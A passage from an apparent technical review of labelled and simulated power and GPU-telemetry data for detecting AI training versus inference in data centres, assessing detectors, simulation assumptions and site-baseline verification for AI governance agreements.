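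The selection isn't complete, because engineers also describe failures that came before a success. Gangidi and colleagues report that an early method of assigning traffic to fixed paths slowed training by more than 30% when a job used only part of a rack, and that several links failed at once more often than expected. These details are especially useful for a classifier because they show how training behaves on a network that isn't working properly. But Meta had the money and staff to fix the problems, at first by doubling the capacity of some links. A country with older equipment or fewer specialists might have to live with such problems for years, and its training traffic would look different from Meta's.

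*Networking for LLM training* gives the network layouts that ByteDance and Alibaba have published, but the exact layout of Microsoft's well-known Eagle supercomputer isn't public. A builder who relies on published accounts will therefore learn most about the companies most willing to publish, which may not be the ones that matter most for an agreement.

The accounts also tend to arrive late:

| Account | Published | What the figures come from | What readers get |
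|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | April 2024 | A100 servers and production clusters | Headroom figures and plots |
| Gangidi and colleagues | August 2024 | Jobs on up to 128 GPUs, late 2023 | Averages and distributions |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Jobs on at least 128 GPUs, early 2024 | Statistics and three sample traces |
| Choukse and colleagues | August 2025 | One job on H100 racks | One power curve and its frequencies |
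| *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* | May 2026 | GB200 cluster of about 100 megawatts | Power limits and plots |

By the time Choukse and colleagues published their H100 curve, they were already testing power smoothing on the newer GB200. This lag matters because power behaviour changes with the hardware. Patel and colleagues designed POLCA around power controls that could take 40 seconds to respond. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that power caps set from within a server take effect far faster on NVIDIA's B200. The level at which a power cap starts to hurt performance also changes between GPU generations, so the paper recommends calibrating the caps automatically. A classifier's power thresholds may also need to be recalibrated with new measurements for each type of chip.

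## Labelled power and telemetry recordings from test machines

Operators publish few labelled signals, so researchers building a training detector usually make their own recordings. They rent or borrow a machine, run a program they have chosen and record what the chips do. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cites accuracy figures for two earlier detectors, one using counters on the chip and the other a current probe. The researchers behind both detectors ran the workloads themselves.

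### Telling architectures apart at MIT

*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) records jobs on an MIT supercomputer with 224 GPU servers. The researchers hoped others would use the data to predict failures, schedule jobs better and save power. A monitoring program read each GPU's utilisation, memory use, temperature and power every 100 milliseconds, 150 times as often as in Acme. Anonymised job numbers match across the files, so a builder can link these readings to the scheduler's entry for the same job, which Acme doesn't allow. But most jobs came from ordinary users and have no label. For ground truth, the researchers ran a much smaller set of known AI programs on public data.

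*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned 3,430 labelled jobs into a public competition. Entrants had to work out from a minute of GPU readings which of 26 neural networks a job was training. Most were image-recognition models, and the only language models were BERT and a smaller relative. Tang and colleagues' best classifier reached 93.0%. An article from MIT gave 95% as the target. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) passed it in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by summarising each job's whole recording instead of one minute.

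Every labelled job was training, so the 95% measures how well a classifier tells one training job from another. The data contain no inference, so they can't show whether it would mistake inference for training. Heim and colleagues later described the result correctly, as telling model architectures apart. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites the competition as evidence that classifiers can separate machine learning from other computing, but the labelled jobs included no other computing.

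The 95% may also be too high for its own task. Each GPU in a job produces its own series of readings, and the 3,430 jobs yielded 19,481 series. Weiss and colleagues put 80% of the series in the training data and the rest in the test set, but don't mention keeping each job's series together. If a job used two GPUs and one of its series was in the test set, the other had an 80% chance of being in the training data. With eight GPUs, at least one of the other seven series would almost certainly be there. GPUs working on the same job tend to do the same things at the same time, so this kind of split can inflate the score.

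### Nine counters on nine kinds of GPU

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) addresses the question an agreement would raise, whether a GPU is training a model. It uses nine readings that NVIDIA's management software provides without slowing the chip: utilisation of the GPU and its memory, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari sampled each reading once a second.

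They made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, with at most eight GPUs in a machine:

| Class | Runs | What they ran |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image models, BERT and GPT-2, fine-tuning, and language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters split across GPUs |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to look like something else |
| Inference | 352 | Language models (264 runs), image classification (49), and other tasks such as speech recognition (39) |
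| Other | 185 | Scientific computing (65), cryptocurrency mining (36), rendering and video (36), idle GPUs (34), miscellaneous (14) |

The runs averaged less than three minutes each. Together they took about 65 hours and used about 117 GPU-hours, an amount Meta's 16,000-GPU training run for Llama 3 would have used in 26 seconds.

Rahman and Tajdari split the recordings into 30-second windows and computed 166 features for each. They then fitted a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which classifies a window through a series of threshold tests and votes on the result. The forest classified 98.2% of cases correctly and detected 98.9% of training, but it also flagged 3.06% of permitted cases as training.

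It isn't entirely clear which runs these figures cover. The paper presents them as a baseline without disguised training, but a footnote gives a count of 1,396 runs, and at most 983 would remain without the disguised ones. According to the abstract, the 98.2% applies to the whole collection, which fits the footnote better.

The 3.06% false-alarm rate also combines easy and hard cases. About a third of the non-training runs were in the "other" class, which includes idle GPUs. If none of those caused a false alarm, and every run contributed the same number of windows, the rate for inference alone would be about 4.7%. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, because of the possible consequences when a cloud company reports an innocent customer to a regulator.

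Some inference is close to training even in these small tests. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each, the number of calculations per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 (35%), it fell within the range for training. Prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly, while decode moved far more data for each calculation. A site that mostly reads documents in large batches, as the offline inference jobs in ASI do, would therefore be harder to tell from training than a chat service that spends most of its time in decode. The 35% is a share of the configurations they chose, so it doesn't measure how common such work is in real data centres.

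Because of this overlap, the classifier version intended for deployment uses how the readings change over time. It first identifies whether a workload is machine learning, using every feature. It then separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which depend heavily on the chip and the model.

### Holding out runs, chips and programs

A new 30-second window began every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows shared half their readings. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs rather than the windows into five groups, so that overlapping windows stayed in the same group. They fitted the classifier to four groups, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set.

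Each workload ran about nine times, though, so the classifier had usually trained on other runs of the program it was tested on. The paper lists 162 distinct workloads, but its three classes add up to 152 in the text and 149 in a table. The average is about nine runs on any of these counts. A stricter test used only ordinary, undisguised workloads and left one out of training at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted workload was 97.6%, which is probably the paper's best guide to how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar program on a similar machine.

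In another test, Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on recordings from eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, for which the paper's table gives 99.80% and its text 99.4%. The table is probably more reliable, since it reports every GPU to two decimal places. On the laptop GPU, the classifier trained on the other eight models scored 100%, while one trained only on the laptop's own recordings scored 95.1%. If both figures cover the same runs, more varied data mattered more than data from the same chip.

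This is encouraging for an inspector who faces a chip that nobody has recorded before, but the test was easier than it sounds. The training data included many of the same programs running on other GPUs, and for most of the chips it also included a closely related chip. When the 80 GB version of the A100 was left out, for example, the 40 GB version stayed in. Only removing the laptop GPU took away a whole generation of NVIDIA hardware.

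When the classifier was fitted to one GPU model and tested on another, its accuracy depended on how similar the two were. Between data-centre chips, accuracy stayed above 90%. From a consumer chip to a data-centre chip, it often fell below 50%, worse than a coin toss. Rahman and Tajdari consider this irrelevant to governance because a regulator could collect data from many kinds of hardware. That works for chips the regulator can buy or rent, but not for those whose identities are disguised in Alibaba's ASI trace. The test also covered only NVIDIA chips.

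The paper also gives a physical reason to expect results to carry over. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens should take about three times as much energy as running inference on them. But the nine counters don't include token counts. An inference service that processes three times as many tokens as a training run could use as much energy, so the classifier has to tell them apart by some other feature.

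### A probe on the power cables

An inspector would prefer not to depend on counters that the operator's software can read first and perhaps alter. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug that measured the whole desktop computer. During ordinary work, each additional watt that the GPU reported corresponded to an additional 0.97 watts at the plug, with a typical error of 38 watts. On an honestly run machine, an inspector can therefore use an outside meter to roughly confirm the GPU's readings, at least where one GPU accounts for most of the changes in power.

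Gargiulo and Kulp did not use the counter. Their probe, a coil clamped around the power cables of a single H200, records only changes in the current. Their 930 ordinary recordings consist of 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work such as sorting numbers or copying memory. They recorded each of seventeen language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, doing inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, training only small additions to the model, and training that adds up gradients over several small batches before each update.

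The classifier, again a two-stage random forest, had an accuracy of 97%, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Testing on models that were absent from the training data is stricter than holding out individual runs, but some of the models are related. Three belong to the Qwen3 family, so the classifier could have been fitted to the 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions and tested on the 8-billion-parameter one. Each combination of model and task also has ten recordings, so there are far fewer than 930 independent examples.

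Both this detector and Rahman and Tajdari's do worse on some training that has been deliberately disguised.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update made training especially easy to recognise. During the forward and backward passes, the chip does a lot of computation and draws a lot of current. During the update, it mostly moves weights and related numbers between memory and the processor, and the current becomes quieter. The inference recordings have no such memory-heavy phase because the researchers simulated only prefill, in which the model read batches of texts, each 512 tokens long, and generated nothing.

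The inference recordings cover prefill but not decode. Prefill is the part of inference most like training, so separating the two is a real achievement. But during decode, the chip spends time waiting for memory. A service that alternates between reading prompts and generating answers might therefore switch between busy and quiet phases in a way that resembles the passes and updates of training. Nobody can tell from these recordings how often the classifier would mistake such a service for training.

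Gargiulo and Kulp also chose their settings so that every five-second training recording contained at least one complete update. In a large run, a step can take much longer. If a step lasted 20 seconds and its update half a second, fewer than a quarter of five-second recordings would contain the whole update. An inspector could record for longer, but the classifier would then need examples of long steps.

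When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate from about ten million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. The rack and building meters that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* considers more realistic for an agreement are thousands of times slower still, at about ten readings a second. Such meters can show only variations slower than five cycles a second, and the coil barely responds below 34 cycles a second, so lowering the recordings' sampling rate isn't enough to imitate a building meter. A builder could still use the recordings to work out when the chip was busy or quiet, and assume a power level for each state.

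### What certain labels buy

| | MIT Supercloud, labelled jobs | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | GPU counters, ten times a second | Nine GPU counters, once a second | Current in power cables, about ten million times a second |
| Hardware | Servers with two V100s each | Nine NVIDIA models, up to eight GPUs in a machine | One H200 |
| Labelled examples | 3,430 jobs | 1,404 runs | 930 recordings |
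| Inference | None | 352 runs | 170 recordings, prefill only |
| Held out in testing | Individual GPU series | Runs, workloads or GPU models | Language models |
| Accuracy | 95% at naming the architecture | 98.2% at detecting training | 97% at telling training, inference and other work apart |

In all three collections, the people who vouch for the labels also started the programs, so if a classifier's output differs from a label, its builder can be fairly sure that the classifier is wrong. Builders can't be as confident in the job types that users supplied in ASI.

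Running the workloads also lets researchers change one thing at a time. For each model, Gargiulo and Kulp used the same chip for training and inference, and generally the same batch size. By contrast, a classifier fitted to ASI could learn the departments' habits instead of the computation. A researcher who suspects that a rare kind of inference resembles training can also run it, while someone with a production trace can study it only if it occurred and somebody labelled it.

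Gargiulo and Kulp published their recordings. Rahman and Tajdari published the source code for their workloads, so a laboratory could run the same programs on a new chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this kind of measurement to the narrower task of checking whether a chip is running what its operator declared.

Each label describes a whole program, so even a certain label may be wrong for a particular moment. In the MIT competition, the method that reached 93.0% on the middle minute of each recording reached 81.8% on the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that many jobs begin with similar work, such as loading data. A window from that first minute is labelled as training even if the model has not yet processed any examples. More precise labels would require recording when each phase begins and ends, which is easy on a test machine but rare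 in published job records.

### What a test machine can't reproduce

Rahman and Tajdari ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on a single machine, while DeepSeek's own decode timeline comes from a run on 128 GPUs. Both are correctly labelled "DeepSeek-V3 inference", but the single machine sends no caches or tokens to other servers. A classifier trained on the single-machine recordings may therefore have no examples of the physical signal that the 128-GPU run produces.

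The demand in these recordings is also artificial. Gargiulo and Kulp repeated each workload in a continuous loop, so their recordings lack the pauses and bursts of real use. Rahman and Tajdari list data processing and serving many users at once among the gaps in their tests. Replaying published request logs on the test machines would give both studies more realistic timing and prompt lengths.

Training on a single GPU involves no exchange of gradients with other GPUs, so Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognises training largely by the weight update. The drops in the published H100 power curve came from GPUs pausing to synchronise, and a classifier that detects one of these signs won't necessarily detect the other. Rahman and Tajdari used eight GPUs, so their runs do include communication between chips. They expect training across many servers to be distinctive because it needs so much communication,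 which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Cost is one reason for the gap. Recording a job on 2,000 GPUs for one hour would take 17 times as much computing as all of Rahman and Tajdari's runs combined. Cloud companies could afford this, and Heim and colleagues suggest that those with similar hardware could coordinate to build larger labelled datasets. Such datasets would have labels known to be correct and the scale that laboratories lack.

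Without a recording of a whole cluster, a builder could try to estimate its power curve by adding up recordings of single GPUs. The result depends on how closely the GPUs' power rises and falls together, which those recordings don't show. Suppose each of 1,000 GPUs has power that varies by about 100 watts around its average. The total varies by about 100 kilowatts if they all rise and fall together, but by only about 3 kilowatts if they vary independently, because most of the changes cancel out. Microsoft's headroom figures suggest that large training jobs are close to the first case and separate inference servers closer to the second, but they don't show where one model served across many chips would fall.

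## Simulated signals built from published traces and measurements

Request logs record real demand but not power, and power recordings from test machines lack both real demand and the scale of a large cluster. Someone building a classifier can try to simulate the missing data in two ways. In replay, they run a request log through a real or simulated serving system and measure or calculate the resulting power. In parametric modelling, they ignore individual requests and write equations for the power curve, using published figures for how often power rises and falls and by how much.

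Either way, if one of the builder's assumptions is also what separates training from inference, the classifier's test score partly measures that assumption.

### From a request log to a power curve

Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, generate power curves for new request schedules without running a model each time. They first measured GPU power while A100 and H100 servers answered requests with seven language models. For each combination of model, chip and degree of tensor parallelism, they sorted the readings into roughly ten power levels, from idle to full load. Their program then takes three steps:

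1. It puts the requests in a queue, serves at most 64 at a time, and estimates how long each one takes.
2. It counts the active requests at each moment and notes any change since the previous count. From these two numbers, a neural network predicts the server's power level.
3. It draws a power reading at random from the range measured at that level.

The estimate in the first step has roughly this form:

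duration = T_first + n_out × T_token

log T_first = α₀ + α₁ log(n_in + 1) + random error

Here n_in and n_out are the lengths of the prompt and the answer, T_first is the time until the answer begins, and T_token is the time for each further token. The log supplies only the two lengths. The other values depend on the model, the chip and the software.

Suppose three requests arrive every second, each for a 500-token answer. If a token takes 20 milliseconds, a request lasts about 10 seconds (ignoring the prompt), so about 30 are active at once. On a chip half as fast, a request lasts 20 seconds and about 60 are active, close to the limit of 64. The same log therefore produces a curve that stays near the top on the slow chip but has plenty of room to rise on the fast one.

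For most configurations, the median error in total energy was below 5%. Two curves can have the same total energy but different rhythms, so Wilkins and colleagues also checked how strongly successive readings were related, which matters more for a classifier than total energy. But the method can miss some rhythms. If 64 requests finish together and 64 others replace them within the same quarter-second time step, the count of active requests doesn't change, and the generated curve may omit the burst of prefill.

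A builder has to make several other choices that the log leaves open:

- **Batching.** Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, measured 405 serving runs ten times a second. Power rose with the number of simultaneous requests only until the GPU reached its limit, and its steepest changes came at intermediate numbers. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that larger batches also shift energy from prefill to decode.
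- **Layout.** When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the same requests produce two different curves, and *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* describes the one for decode as flat.
- **Software settings.** A serving program can process a long prompt in pieces, alongside the decoding of other requests. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) found that this setting, a default in vLLM, made power change much more slowly without lowering its peak.
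- **Software version.** Wang, Singh and colleagues used vLLM 0.21.0 when they varied the number of simultaneous requests and 0.28.0 for the other main serving runs. A comparison between the two sets could therefore pick up a difference between versions.

Replaying traces on real machines provides measurements in place of some of these estimates, but the experimenter still chooses the conditions. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026) replayed request samples from the Mooncake and Azure logs on servers with separate prefill and decode pools. Every deployment ran at full capacity, and the measurements excluded startup and shutdown. This suits a study of how many servers a company needs, but it gives a classifier examples of steady full load without the quiet hours of the original services.

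### Simulators that predict timing

Several simulators can replace the entire serving system. *Vidur* (2024) predicts response times, throughput and memory use from measurements of the individual operations inside a model, with a reported error below 9% for individual requests. According to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026), Vidur can find the best configuration for a 70-billion-parameter model in about one hour on an ordinary processor, compared with roughly 42,000 GPU-hours on real hardware. *LLMServingSim 2.0* (2026) reports average errors of 2.43% for ordinary models and 1.81% for more complex serving arrangements, measured against a real GPU system running vLLM.

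For training, programs such as ASTRA-sim take execution traces in the Chakra format and predict how long the computations and data exchanges will take. Like the serving simulators, they mainly predict timing, so whoever builds the signal has to convert the timing into power.

A classifier needs more than accurate timing. If a one-second cycle comes out 9% too long, its frequency falls from 1 hertz to 0.92, but a detector that searches a wide range would still find it. A conversion to power that gave every busy moment the same value would be worse, because the cycle could disappear even if every response time were correct.

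### Ko and Zhu's equations for training

Parametric models are common in research on power grids, where engineers want to know whether a data centre's swings could destabilise the network. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, describe training as a repeating cycle of computing and synchronising. For the i-th cycle, leaving out the fast random noise within each phase:

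length: Tᵢ = 1 / (f₀(1 + ξᵢ))

power while computing: P(1 + aᵢ)

power while synchronising: P(1 − bᵢ)

The frequency f₀ is fixed for each run, P is the run's normal computing power, and the random numbers ξᵢ, aᵢ and bᵢ make each cycle slightly different. On average, aᵢ is zero and bᵢ is 0.3. A run at 1 hertz that computes 70% of the time would therefore alternate between 0.7 seconds at full power and 0.3 seconds at about 70% of full power.

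| | Training | Fine-tuning | Basis for the training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles per second | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–0.7 | Reports of grid oscillations near 1 hertz |
| Share of each cycle spent computing | 55–80% | 70–90% | Published GPU profiles |
| Average drop while synchronising | 30% | 80% | A published power study |

These values have some basis in measurement, but Ko and Zhu had no facility-scale recordings to test the combined model against, because such data are proprietary. They report that its curves look similar to public traces, and that researchers from Amazon's cloud business and Meta found the behaviour consistent with their experience. This supports the general shape, but it doesn't show how often real runs fall outside the chosen ranges. Choukse and colleagues, for example, reported both faster and slower cycles.

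Other grid models also differ in the shape of the power signal. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike in power at synchronisation, where Ko and Zhu have a drop. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* includes sustained square waves and, in some cases, a faster fluctuation of 5 to 30 hertz within the busy phase. A detector that looks for any steady rhythm could handle all of these, but a classifier fitted to the exact waveform might not.

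Ko and Zhu scale up to a whole facility by treating it largely as an enlarged GPU. They assign 90% of the AI load to one run and the rest to smaller jobs, a split they call an educated estimate. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) warns that a model calibrated on one job can fail for a facility, and vice versa. Ko and Zhu also assume that separate jobs rise and fall independently, so their power swings partly cancel. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) questions this assumption for jobs that share a power cap, because throttling one job could affect the timing of another.

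Ko and Zhu left inference out because they considered it intermittent, small and mostly located elsewhere. That is a reasonable simplification for a study of grid oscillations, but a classifier meant to tell training from inference needs inference signals too.

### Tracking a rhythm in simulated power

Kimpson, Baker and Graham added a model of inference in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and used the simulated training and inference signals to test a detector. They also let the training frequency drift, because real runs speed up and slow down as hardware overheats or network links get congested.

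Their detector cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then searches for the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest oscillation without jumping around too much:

V = (1/N) × max [sum of L(kⱼ, j) − λ × sum of |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the frequency that the path takes in frame j. L is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median for the frame, and λ sets the penalty for changing frequency. A high score V means a rhythm persisted through the recording, even if it drifted. The method, Viterbi tracking, was first used in this form in sonar, to follow a faint tone whose pitch wanders.

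The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of simulated honest recordings exceeded it. With 200 recordings per class, the tracker detected all the training recordings when the frequency drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96% at the largest drift, 1.5 hertz. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift and 23% at 0.4 hertz.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. At two, cycles faster than 1 hertz appeared in the simulation at a false, lower frequency, and the tracker found them there. A meter that filters out fast variation would need about 3.4 readings a second.

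Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to hide training. The tracker detected at least 95% of recordings in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. The most effective strategy randomly varies the amount of work in each training step, and its strongest version hid 73% of five-minute recordings. A test that combined a whole day of recordings still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, a 30-million-parameter model trained this way needed 93% more data to reach the same result. It is not known whether a frontier model would need a similar increase.

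### The rhythm that inference lacks

In the same paper, the power of an inference service, as a fraction of its peak, is

B + A[1 + m·u(t)]·b(t) + prefill pulses

B is a constant load of 0.5. The function b(t) is random noise spread across frequencies from 0.1 to 4 hertz. A sets the size of the noise, and m·u(t) makes it slowly grow and shrink. Prefill adds short pulses at random times. No term repeats at a steady interval, so the simulated service has no periodic signal for the tracker to follow.

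The separation between the classes is therefore partly assumed, because the detector looks for a cycle and only the training equation contains one. An idealised test given the average spectrum of both classes detected every training recording. This shows that the two sets of equations are easy to tell apart, but it can't show that real clusters are.

Kimpson and colleagues leave the rhythm out of their simulated inference signal because modern serving software adds and removes requests at every decoding step, so the work keeps changing and should have no characteristic frequency. They also chose the amplitudes so that inference has more power than training in the searched band, making it "a loud confound rather than a quiet one".

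The extra loudness gives less protection than it seems to. The tracker compares each frequency with the median of its own frame, so making random noise louder at every frequency barely changes the score. The noise doesn't hide training either, because the simulated facility runs a large training job instead of the inference service. Loud inference may make the test easier by masking the small, permitted training jobs. In a facility with hundreds of independent servers, much of the noise would cancel out, and the rhythm of those permitted jobs might become visible and cause false alarms.

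The prefill term is also very small. Pulses arrive every 12.5 seconds on average, last a tenth of a second and add 15% of peak power, so they contribute about 0.1% of peak power on average. Wilkins and colleagues put prefill at 80–90% of a GPU's rated power and decode at 40–60%. A busy server may also do prefill much more often than the simulation assumes.

Measurements show that power use during inference can rise and fall periodically. Wang, Singh and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever another finished. Because the requests started together and finished at similar times, their replacements also started together, and the power pattern repeated with each batch. The period was close to the average time per request. If a token takes 20 milliseconds, 100-token answers would give a cycle of about two seconds, or 0.5 hertz, which is inside the tracker's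 search range. With 500-token answers, the basic cycle would take 10 seconds and fall outside that range.

This is a plausible way to run a large evaluation or document-processing job. But the rhythm depends on answers of similar length, which the researchers could set in their controlled tests. With more varied answers, requests would soon finish at different times. Batches on separate servers could also drift out of sync, and their swings would then partly cancel at a building's meter. So the recordings show that inference can have a steady rhythm, but not how often a whole facility would have one.

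Even a small share of rhythmic inference could cause many false alarms. Suppose 10% of an honest site's five-minute recordings come from batch jobs with a strong cycle in the search range, and the tracker flags all of them. If it also flags 1% of the other recordings, the overall false-alarm rate is 10.9%. Kimpson and colleagues' square-wave test confirms that this failure can also occur in their model.

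They acknowledge most of this. They say that the evidence is synthetic, that they haven't checked the inference model against measured traces, and that compliant inference can be periodic, for example in bulk evaluation or on prefill-only servers. They describe a detection as evidence of a training-like schedule, not proof of training. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms at each facility and setting the threshold from that facility's own recordings. But an operator who knew the list could move its training to a listed frequency, and a verifier would need to be sure that the recordings contained no training.

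Some of the results don't depend on the inference model. A meter that reads too slowly will miss a one-second cycle whatever else the facility does, and a test for a fixed frequency will perform poorly on a drifting one. The figures most vulnerable to the circularity are the false-alarm rate and the detection rates that the researchers calculated at a threshold set from it.

### Recordings from up to 64 GPUs

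For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded processor and GPU power every tenth of a second on servers with four H100s each at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 70B on 2 to 16 servers and trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 1 to 16. For inference, they ran Llama-3 70B on one server, both in batches and with requests arriving over time. The recordings are public.

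The training runs give some support to Ko and Zhu's picture of chips whose power rises and falls together. The standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, increasing eightfold from 2 to 16 servers. If the servers had varied independently, it would have increased only about 2.8-fold. However, the standard deviation covers the whole session, including the slow start and the pauses for evaluation, which would also affect all servers at once. It therefore doesn't isolate the variation from individual training steps.

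Some batch inference runs had pronounced dips, and a steady stream of inference requests also produced sudden drops. Vercellino and colleagues don't report whether the drops came at regular intervals. Running the tracker on these recordings would be an easy first check on its false alarms, since ten readings a second is more than fast enough. The steady-stream tests lasted three minutes and the batch runs at most about 85 seconds, so the check would have to use recordings shorter than the original five minutes.

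Vercellino and colleagues used simulation to scale their server power recordings up to whole facilities. They combined the recordings with published traces, using job patterns from Acme for a 10-megawatt training site and request patterns from Azure for a 1-megawatt inference site. They simulated a year in one-minute steps, which are too long to show a training cycle. They also spread the inference requests evenly within each step, which removes short bursts.

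At this time scale, the two sites can look alike. The table gives each site's highest power over the year divided by its average, for four levels of use:

| Average share of servers in use | Training and fine-tuning site | Inference site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

At 40% use or more, an inspector could hardly tell the sites apart by this ratio. The table shows how strongly the chosen level of use can affect a simulated signal, even when every server's power comes from a measurement. It doesn't show how busy real sites are, because the researchers chose those levels.

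All the inference recordings come from one server, so scaling them up raises the same problem as adding up single-GPU recordings. A classifier might label the combined signal as training if the builder starts hundreds of copies of a recording at the same moment, but as inference if the copies start at random moments.

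## Reference recordings made on the inspected hardware

An inspector with access to a site can avoid many of these assumptions by recording the site's real inference service instead of simulating one. The operator declares what work the machines do, and the inspector records the physical signal while they do it. These recordings become the reference for that site, and the inspector looks for departures from them. The ground truth then has to cover only the work this operator has declared, rather than every kind of training and inference.

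### Three sources of examples

Scher and Thiergart contrast this with a default approach, in which one country runs many labelled workloads on its own chips, fits a general classifier and applies it to another country's data centre. One problem is the mismatch between the two sites' hardware and software. Another is that the operator may be able to disguise training. For example, if training used 40% of a chip's capacity and inference used 20%, the operator could slow training to 20%. Training would then take twice as long, which a determined state might accept.

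Their alternative relies on temporary access to the operator's code:

1. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while inspectors check the code.
2. The inspectors record power, network traffic or other signals and fit a classifier to them.
3. The inspectors give up code access but keep measuring. They don't need to see the code again as long as the signals match.
4. If the signals depart from the reference, or the operator introduces a new type of workload, the inspectors review the code again.

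Hidden training can get past a general classifier just by looking unlike training, but to get past a site baseline it has to look like one particular declared workload, such as an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B running on 128 H100s. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of the site-baseline approach "High", with less than two years of development, compared with "Medium" for power draw or utilisation alone. They expect a few popular workloads to occupy a large share of the chips, so a modest set of recordings might cover most of a site's computing.

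The main drawback is that inspectors would see valuable secrets. They might have to live on site for a while, with limited contact with their home country. But they wouldn't need to see users' data. A model should produce nearly the same signal when answering questions about sports as about cybersecurity, so the operator could use harmless prompts during the recording.

Baker and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the verifier runs the declared workloads in its own small, physically secured cluster, records the signals, and compares them with the operator's. The operator then doesn't control the reference recordings, but the verifier needs hardware sufficiently similar to the operator's, and a hidden backdoor in the chips could undermine the comparison. An operator might also find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and use the rest for other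 work. Baker and colleagues recommend studying whether this is possible.

| | General classifier | Site baseline | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the examples come from | The verifier's chips | The operator's chips | The verifier's chips |
| What they contain | Permitted and prohibited work | Declared work | Declared work |
| What has to stay similar | Chips, models and software at both sites | The same site over time | Chips at both sites |
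| What an alarm means | The work looks like training | The work doesn't match the declaration | The work doesn't match the declaration |

### Attributes and templates in warhead verification

Nuclear arms control has faced a similar choice. If a treaty limits the number of warheads, inspectors have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* describes two approaches. An attribute system checks a few agreed properties. One Russian system, built with American support, tested whether an object contained more than 2 kilograms of plutonium and less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. A template system records the radiation "fingerprint" of a reference warhead and checks whether other objects match it.

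A general classifier resembles an attribute system, because both look for properties that a whole class should share. A site baseline resembles a template. According to Yan and Glaser, experts generally consider templates harder to cheat and best suited to inspecting many items of the same type. A template can also be very simple. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that identifies plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, from 16 numbers.

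A match is meaningless if the reference warhead was a fake. Yan and Glaser call proving that the reference is real the most fundamental challenge. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a country's deterrent depends on having real warheads there. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats the question as open, because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of how a country has handled its stockpile.

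An inspector of a data centre could borrow this idea by recording randomly chosen servers from a service that is answering real customers. The operator would find it hard to fake the inference, because customers would notice. But a chip can do other work as well, so a functioning service doesn't show that the recording contains only inference. The reference would also go out of date faster than a warhead's, because operators often change their models and serving software.

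Secrecy is another shared problem. Warhead inspectors can use an information barrier, a sealed system that processes the secret measurements and shows only "yes" or "no". A data-centre reference might need one too, since the MIT competition showed that GPU readings can reveal which neural network a chip is training. But *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that this moves the problem to the barrier, which both sides must check for hidden functions.

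### One-class detection on an H200

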